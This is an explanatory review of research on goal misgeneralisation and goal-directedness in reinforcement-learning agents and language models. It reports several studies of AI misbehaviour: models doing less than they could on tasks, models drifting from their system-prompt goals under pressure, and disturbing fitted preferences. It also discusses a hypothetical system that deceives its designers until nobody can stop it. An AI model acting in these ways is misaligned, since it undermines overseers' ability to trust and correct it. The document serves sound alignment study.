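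"Reach the end" could mean that the agent was moving right or that it was heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" is the better description. But the program's critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and these values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

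Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new conditions but a goal still describes it better than a table of responses does. Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on artificial paths across a gridworld. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the goal's old position came from an agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting square. The definition therefore separates pursuing the wrong goal from failing to pursue any goal in a simple case, but they admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

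### The same training, different goals

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, apparently because its behaviour depended more on colour than on shape.

For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The first 100 were trained to find a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting state and the mazes it is trained on. Most of them later chose a yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

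The explanation seems to be how computers represent colour. A yellow pixel is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either. An agent that looks for red can see the yellow gem but not a green line, while one that looks for green can see both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that chose the line were looking for green. Both methods work perfectly in training, and which one an agent learns is a matter of chance. Most of the agents remained competent in the new mazes, where a trained agent typically needed about four steps to reach an object and one moving at random needed about 96.

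They then trained 512 agents to find a white line. Exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who had tested the other 511 would have had no reason to expect this. If larger systems are similar, even someone who knew everything about a system's training might be able to infer only the probability that it has a certain goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any system that learns. Borrowing from the intentional stance, they call behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if it performs that task well there. A system's behaviour in training can therefore be consistent with several goals at once. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in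 the correct order, which it can learn by following an expert bot. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept losing points, although it could observe its score, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

A language model made a similar mistake without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten example dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. When they gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, it often asked, "What's 6?" Every example contained two unknowns, so the examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering".

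They acknowledge that their account does not predict which goal a system will learn. They also designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. An observer who expected each system to keep doing what its trainers had rewarded would have been wrong, so the experiments support Shah's objection but do not answer it.

### How many unusual levels are enough?

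Training on more varied levels often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few unusual levels may not be enough.

In one of the study's three tasks, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose each level is worth at most one point and the cheese is somewhere else in one level in a hundred. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. In practice, training stops once a policy is good enough. If that means within 0.01 points of the best possible average score, training may never correct this mouse. In two of the tasks, ordinary training kept producing policies with the wrong goal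 until the right and wrong goals required different behaviour in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third, 1 per cent was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner. They prove that a policy that comes close to minimising its worst shortfall must do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. The strongest version in their experiments worked even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels was unusual. However, it needed the best possible score in each level, which trainers often don't know. A version that had to estimate that score did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. The method also assumes that trainers can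 create the unusual situations in advance and reward the right behaviour in them.

### Two treatments and an unknown world model

In these experiments, the observers were unsure of the agent's goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that prediction can also fail when the observer knows the goal exactly. They assume that a system has a world model, which represents how the environment responds to actions, and that it chooses the action with the highest average utility according to that model. The observer cannot see the model, but has records of the results of every action in the original environment and knows that the model predicts those results correctly.

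Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. In a simplified version, two in five patients have good blood pressure. B works on all of these patients, and A works on half of them. Each treatment works on a third of the other patients. Overall, B works on 60 per cent of patients and A on 40 per cent, so the system prescribes B.

Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure, and they tell the system about the drug. B seems the obvious choice, because it did better on patients with good blood pressure. But those patients may have had good blood pressure because they were fit, and B may work on fit people rather than on people with good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that agree about everything in the original environment but disagree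 about what happens with the drug:

| Situation | A works on | B works on | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can still set some limits. Patients who already had good blood pressure, 40 per cent of the total, should respond as before, and B works on all of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond when their blood pressure is good, so B could work on anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of patients. By the same reasoning, A could work on anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

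Bellot and colleagues define a system's preference gap as the difference between two actions' average utilities according to its world model. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment B is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment A is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other were above zero. Both gaps are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

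More generally, when the system decides without seeing anything else about the patient, the observer can rule out A exactly when

P(good pressure and success | B) > P(good pressure and success | A) + 1 − P(good pressure | A).

The left side is the lowest success rate that B could have with the drug, and the right side is the highest that A could have. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the condition can hold only when more than half of the original patients had good blood pressure. In the example, only 40 per cent did, so no recorded success rates could have ruled out either treatment.

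The records are more useful when the new condition was already common. Suppose that 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that patients who had good blood pressure and responded to B made up 80 per cent of all patients, while those who had it and responded to A made up only 10 per cent. If the drug gave everyone good blood pressure, B would work on at least 80 per cent of patients and A on at most 20 per cent, so an observer could be certain that the system wouldn't choose A.

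Evidence from several environments can narrow the limits further. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no records can rule out any action. The limits also depend on whether the system has the goal the observer thinks it has. Suppose it has learned its own measure of success, which is favourable in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the real outcome is good. The guaranteed limits then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects its measure with the real outcome, the observer learns nothing, because both limits fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

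These limits take into account every world model that fits the records, however odd. An observer who thinks some models are more likely than others could still reasonably bet that the system will choose B, but couldn't guarantee it, which matters if A is dangerous. The limits also apply to what the system does before it has experienced the drug. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents avoids this difficulty by letting the system learn the effects of a change before checking how it behaves.

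### Choosing the environments

An observer who can choose the conditions can learn much more about an agent's goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that many reward functions fit the same behaviour in a single environment. Unless these functions differ only in scale, which does not affect behaviour, they would make different behaviour optimal in some other environment. Langosco and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralisation to this kind of ambiguity.

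Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through it whenever that doesn't make the journey longer. An observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, y must be worth something to it. The distances at which it switches also indicate how much y is worth compared with x.

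Amin and Singh then imagine an observer who can make any action lead anywhere. The observer first finds the best square with a knockout tournament, pairing up the squares and letting the agent either stay on a square or move to the other one in its pair. Each choice shows which of the two squares the agent likes at least as much as the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst square in the same way. For each remaining square, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst squares. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent switches, and the odds at that point give the value of the square.

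With 100 squares and values on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 environments are enough to find every value to within 0.01. In general, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of squares and ε is the largest error allowed.

Most experimenters can't choose where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also tried a version in which the observer could only build walls. They gave simulated agents a 10-by-10 board with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method's largest error in estimating a square's worth averaged more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 after 25 randomly chosen mazes. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to programs that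 try to learn an expert's goals.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally in every environment, even one the observer has just invented. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An observer who assumed it was acting optimally would have wrongly concluded that it preferred to be there.

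The agent's reward for each square must also stay the same throughout. If a mouse wants cheese, its reward for a square would seem to change whenever the cheese moved, unless the description of each situation included the cheese's location. No number of environments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so Amin and Singh ask only that their method work for agents that care about something.

Finally, the observer has to be able to create conditions in which systems with different goals would act differently. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that has a goal its designers would reject and knows that they may shut it down if it acts badly. During training, it would behave exactly like a system with the goal they intended. To tell the two apart by behaviour, the designers would have to make the system believe that nobody could stop it, without letting it do any harm.

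## Do language models pursue the goals they are given?

Language models usually pursue the goals people give them, but in several experiments they did less than they could have, and in others they changed their behaviour when the surrounding text favoured doing something else. They are easier to test than mice in one respect, because an experimenter can write the goal into the prompt, the text a model receives before it responds, but the experimenter still has to explain the failures. A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be able to measure them well but not do so. MEG, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, can't distinguish between these explanations.

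### One measurement per block

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues try to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal, and they measure it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score),

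where each score is an average over many attempts.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks it is given. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, a single reading is off by about 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.2.

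With five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best two make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 but averages only 16.6. Its score is (16.6 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.8. A less capable model that could average at most 16.6 would score 1 for building equally tall towers.

Everitt and colleagues test a model's abilities separately to find out how well they allow it to perform. They ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. A simulation then adds one of these errors to the height of each block in the tower task, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations is the best score the model's measuring ability allows.

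In another task, the model gets the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. This tests whether the model will think hard, so the separate tests cover thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best one. In a harder version, the model also has to build the towers while one in five of its actions is replaced by a random one and passages from Wikipedia interrupt its work. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

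Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, which is taller than any block in the experiment. The length of the text the models had to process didn't explain the decline.

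A model could score high without doing the task well. No model could build the two equal towers perfectly amid the interruptions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored high because they did about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

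The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues made a tower of blocks collapse and recorded whether each model rebuilt it. This suggests that a model's tendency to make an effort is general to some extent, though all the tasks involved blocks.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers taller, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them shorter, but even the encouraged model's towers were far shorter than its measuring allowed. More recent models also do better when encouraged, which suggests that they too had been doing less than they could. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, four kinds of writing task. Adding a plea to do well reliably improved the work in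 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, according to language models that judged it without knowing which version was which. These judges preferred the encouraged version in 77 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties.

The weak point of the measure is its estimate of ability. If a model is careless in the separate tests as well, its ability looks lower than it is and its score comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks take less motivation than large ones, which seems reasonable but isn't guaranteed. The score can also come out too low if a model does badly because it can't see how the parts of a task fit together, although, judging by the logs, this was rare. A model's developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short, so a model that measures each block once could be trading the tower off against brevity, much as an animal trades food off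 against the effort of getting it.

The results also come from models that newer ones have since replaced. Everitt and colleagues tested the models in March and April 2025. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues took a different approach to the problem of ability in their study of GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model that made more mistakes on larger boards and on boards with more walls. They altered each board without changing its difficulty, by rotating it, reflecting it, flipping it along its diagonal, or swapping the starting square with the goal. The model's performance showed no statistically significant difference on any of their measures. A model that had only learned to favour one direction would probably have done worse on some of the altered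 boards.

They then blocked the way to the goal with a locked door and put a key elsewhere on the board. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. We would expect this of a system that pursues a goal, since a step away from the goal makes sense only as a way to reach it.

With the door removed but the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few mistakes on this board, but three quarters of them were steps towards the key. Another board had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key about two times in three. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs on this board, against 76 per cent on the same board without the key.

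Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. If so, one could say that it wants to reach the goal and wrongly believes the key may be useful, or that it slightly likes keys. Tests with a locked door can't distinguish these explanations, because the key is useful there. An experimenter could put a worthless object on the board that games don't treat as useful, such as a brick, and see whether the model collects it too.

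To find out how the model represented the board, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that predict information from a network's internal activity. Their best probe correctly identified about 70 per cent of squares as wall, open floor, goal or the model's own position. It recovered the walls poorly, but its estimates of the model's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest boards.

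Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real board, 58 per cent on average would have been right on the blurred map that the probe recovered. Many of the errors may therefore come from pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map. On the mazes with the most walls, where the model made the most errors, the figure was only 37 per cent.

Another probe tried to recover the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 42 per cent of the time just before the model reasoned about the board and 66 per cent just after, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. Before the reasoning, it recovered the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and the model's moves didn't change when the experimenters altered the activity in a single layer at the places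 they had probed.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether models keep to a goal for much longer than the few dozen moves it takes to reach a square. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and was given a goal, such as maximising profits, in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). Each stock suited either this goal or a rival one, such as minimising carbon emissions. The model could buy and sell stocks every quarter.

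The experimenters pressured the models with news of successful competitors and emails from unhappy clients and staff, none of which directly told the model to change its goal. They measured goal drift as the share of the available money that the model invested in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invested in them under pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2.

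When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift. The drift under the simpler prompt may not have been a failure, since a human manager whose clients kept asking for a greener fund might well give them one unless the employer had ruled it out. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or honesty, such as by describing how a change would help pension funds. This suggests that the models were weighing the goal in the prompt against values from their training.

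A firm prompt was not enough when the goal required a change of behaviour. In another version, the model had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after pursuing profit for 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens), but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were more likely to keep the wrong stocks they already had than to buy new ones.

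The distance from the instructions does not seem to explain most of the drift, because most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length. When they replaced the model's own past replies with gibberish, drift rose with the number of replies. They conclude that the models tend to continue whatever pattern is in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive. A model that copies gibberish can't trade at all, so a high score in that test shows that it copies, not that it has taken up the rival goal.

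Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a firm prompt, none of the newer models showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already let drift, along with the full record of GPT-4o mini's actions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

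Some of this was due to the prompt's wording. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that it had to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Without that instruction, buying the right stocks and leaving the old ones alone could be a reasonable reading of the task.

In a further test, similar to the devaluation experiments on rats, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched. The models that kept seeking profit may have missed the new instruction, or they may have given more weight to their own record of past decisions than to an instruction that conflicted with it. The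 fund's good results over the first 15 quarters could not have shown which models were still using their instructions.

### Different mistakes or the same one?

When a model fails at a task, it may be steadily pursuing something else, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to tell which by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing its error into two parts:

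error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, all of it from variance. If it answers 12 and 16 equally often, the error is 20, with 16 from bias and 4 from variance, so variance accounts for a fifth of it. Hägele and colleagues call this fraction error-incoherence.

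Hägele and colleagues measured the share of language models' error that came from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

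Hard questions make models reason for longer, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and more scattered answers. To check this, long and short attempts at the same question were compared. The long attempts were about as accurate but more scattered. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests instead that a long chain of plausible reasoning can reach more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions and might appear whoever answered them.

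RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to the word "incoherent". The measure is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that almost never errs can still score close to 1 if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. He also thinks the results on size are mixed at best. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for a careless blog post that accompanied it but defended the measure. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so it is useful to know what the remaining errors will look like. He added that if a system deceived people to reach some outcome of its own, its errors would show up as bias, because it would reach that outcome consistently.

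That is true only if the experimenters measure the right outcome. Consider a student who wants to fail a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and who repeats the test many times. These are the results if we apply the formula to the student's answers, using squared error:

| How the student answers | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 0 |
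| Picks one of the three wrong options at random | 1/3 |
| Guesses among all four options | 1/2 |

The student in the second row pursues one goal throughout and always achieves it, but a third of the error counts as scattered because the student has several ways to fail. Older theorists took this ability to reach the same goal in different ways as a sign of purpose. If the experimenters recorded only whether each answer was wrong, the student's behaviour would be fully consistent. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers because measuring bias requires them, and they acknowledge that hidden goals need other methods. Their results are better evidence about how models get hard questions wrong than about whether a model has a goal of its own.

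### Choosing between a parrot and a law

Some researchers look for a model's own goals by asking what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, to 23 models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, allowing for some randomness.

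A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the traveller's preferences among Rome, Paris and Berlin. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing; GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have acquired value systems that nobody intended.

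Shah's twitching robot shows that having a utility function means little in itself. The functions fitted to language models' choices are not trivial in this way, though, because they also predict choices that weren't used to fit them. When Zhou and Ackerman repeated the method on newer models, the functions predicted 94 per cent of such choices.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. They wrote three worse and three better versions of 100 of the original outcomes, then compared each original and its six variants with 30 other outcomes. As the versions improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them. For example, someone who prefers a week in the mountains to a new bicycle should also prefer a better week in the mountains to the same bicycle.

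On average, 59.5 per cent of the resulting curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80 per cent when it reasoned first. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 passed less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4. Misunderstanding which version was better doesn't explain the failures, because the models picked the better one 97 per cent of the time when they saw two versions of the same outcome side by side.

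The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. Most curves followed a steady trend closely, and knowing which version was on offer helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held out. The models seem to have preferences that roughly predict their choices but don't show exactly where they would stop preferring one thing to another.

The inconsistencies may also have a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Across many choices, they found more circular preferences like this than any single ranking with random noise would produce. A mixture of several rankings,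 with the model following one of them on each occasion, often predicted a model's choices better. They suggest thinking of a model as a parliament of perspectives picked up from millions of writers.

But Chawla and colleagues also needed several rankings to describe some models' answers about which of two American cities has more people. OLMo 3 7B's answers required the equivalent of almost five. These questions are about facts, not values, and the model may simply be making different mistakes at different times. Such mistakes could also explain some of the apparent plurality in moral choices. A single ranking was enough to describe the moral choices of another model, Gemma 4 31B.

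A preference that a model expresses when asked is a goal only if it also affects what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman tested for such an effect by telling models that their essay or translation was an entry in a competition, and that if it won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome in 51 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and no combination of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

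The models did produce worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when no sponsor was mentioned. They may have been doing the same decent job for any acceptable cause, as a professional translator would whatever they thought of the client. The experiment therefore shows that the prospect of a preferred outcome doesn't make the models write better, but their preferences could still matter when they have to choose between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations.

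### What has the goal?

When a language model runs a fund for profit, it's unclear what has the goal. It could be the trained model, which may be taking part in thousands of conversations at once, or the character it plays in them, or only the one conversation in which it runs the fund.

Some evidence suggests that goal-directedness is a property of the model. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and GPT-5.1 returned to its goal when given the same transcript that led Qwen3-235B away from it. But only how well a model pursues its goal carries over in these results, since the goal itself came from the prompt. The same model can manage one fund for profit and another for low emissions at the same time, and neither goal would help predict what it will do in a third conversation about translating a poem. The goal that fits all its conversations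 is closer to "follow the instructions", much like the goal of the robot that fetches whichever ball it is asked for.

The particular goal of making a profit may be better attributed to the conversation than to the model. The drift continued when Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o mini. Arike and colleagues had seen a similar effect in both directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to buy the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's records, which it never did when continuing its own, and GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's. However, most of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

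Ajayi and colleagues describe the view, which they trace to Shanahan and others, that a model is a superposition of many possible characters, one of which emerges in a given conversation. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did better work when the prompt described them as "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". Judges preferred the world-class version in 61 per cent of comparisons overall and 74 per cent for essays. The model may have played a more gifted character, or it may have responded to the flattery as it would to a request for more effort.

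A character is worth adding to the account if it explains something that the instructions and the conversation don't. The best example in these experiments is the effect of emails that appealed to helpfulness. The fund's system prompt said nothing about being helpful to pensioners, but the models responded as a helpful assistant might, and developers train many models to act like one across all their conversations. Knowing what character a model usually plays helps predict whether such an email will work, but the prompt and the record of past trades are more useful for predicting which stocks the model will buy if nobody writes to it.

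## Is behaviour enough, or does the inside of the system matter?

If we knew how a system would behave in every possible situation, we could predict it without looking inside. We never know this about complicated systems, so learning how they work helps us predict what they would do in situations where we haven't observed them. It is harder to say whether the inside would still matter if we knew all of a system's behaviour. If two systems would always act alike, could one of them have thoughts and goals while the other had none?

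### Aunt Bertha on tape

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against the view that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent, in the sense of being able to think at all.

Block imagines a judge who converses with a machine for an hour by typing. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. An enormous team writes down every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores them all. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that match everything so far, and continues in the same way.

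The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares it to a man who seems like a genius at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by accident, because it only searches a list.

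He accepts that Martians might be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour are too simple to count as thinking.

Block extends the argument from typing to everything a person does. If a robot's senses supply limited detail, it can have only finitely many histories, and a table could list a response to each. Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A computer on Mars controls a human body by radio, using a vast list of what a typical person would do after each possible history. An observer could predict the body's movements very well by supposing that it wants the sandwich it is reaching for. On Dennett's definition, this is enough for the body to want the sandwich, whereas Peacocke and Block would say that it has no desires.

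*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

### A table larger than the universe

Block considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. According to an estimate he cites, English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each possible remark would make the table much smaller, but it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge contributes half of the sentences.

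Dennett raised a version of this objection at a conference in 1978, in a reply to an early draft of Block's paper. According to Block, Dennett favoured defining intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra remark multiplies the work required. This definition would rule out the table.

Block answers that Dennett has given up the idea that behaviour is enough, because the new condition concerns how the machine produces its replies. He also finds the condition unclear. If a machine only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion until the conversation is over, a cleverly compressed table might pass a short test, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail.

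Dennett's reply doesn't defeat Block's objection in principle. Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so he needs only the possibility of a machine that looks up whole conversations, and the size of the universe is irrelevant. But the reply does show why Block's machine shouldn't worry anyone studying real machines. A machine that fits in a room and can discuss anything for an hour must use a more compact method than a table of whole conversations, so its behaviour is good evidence of how it works inside. Behaviour is weaker evidence for simple tasks, because a complete table may be small enough to build. Such a table is feasible for noughts and crosses, so playing well doesn't show that a player searches ahead.

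### Shimi and Ngo

AI alignment researchers have had a similar argument with a more practical aim. In 2020 Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends on behaviour, not structure. He wanted to use the concept to predict whether AI systems will be safe and useful. He reasoned that safety and usefulness depend only on what a system does, so two systems that behave the same in all situations should count as equally goal-directed.

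One reader pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow, because goal-directedness may be a cause of behaviour. Whether a car reaches the next town depends only on how it moves, but having petrol in the tank is a cause of that movement rather than a fact about it. Shimi accepted the criticism but not the view that goals are structural. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he argues that people worry about goal-directed systems because of certain behaviours, and that even a structural definition would have to pick out systems that behave in those ways. He agrees that investigators will probably need to know about a system's structure to find out whether it behaves in those ways.

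Richard Ngo's example was AlphaGo, which chooses its go moves by searching through possible continuations. Without the search, the network that evaluates positions still plays very well. It would be difficult to tell the two players apart by watching them, but knowing which one searches helps to predict what each will do in a new position. Ngo also doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically but thought in very different ways. In theory, an infinite lookup table could match the behaviour of a system that thinks, but he thought such a remote case should not shape our everyday concepts. He compared letting it do so to rejecting the ordinary concept of length because a rocket engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light.

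Shimi and Ngo therefore agree about most of what an investigator should do, and disagree mainly about what "goal-directed" should mean. Deception is the difficult case in practice. A reader asked Shimi about a system that temporarily behaves in whatever way suits its plans. He replied that it would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. That is probably true, but this behaviour would come too late to be a useful warning if the system waited until nobody could stop it.

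### A queen that comes out early

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* defines a system as mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues that goal. This differs from behavioural goal-directedness in the same way that valuing telling the truth differs from tending to tell it. The post conjectures that, under certain conditions, systems that behave as if they had goals will also have a separate goal and a process that pursues it. It leaves open whether rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments. A maze-solver, for example, might have good rules for choosing turns, or it might search systematically for the exit.

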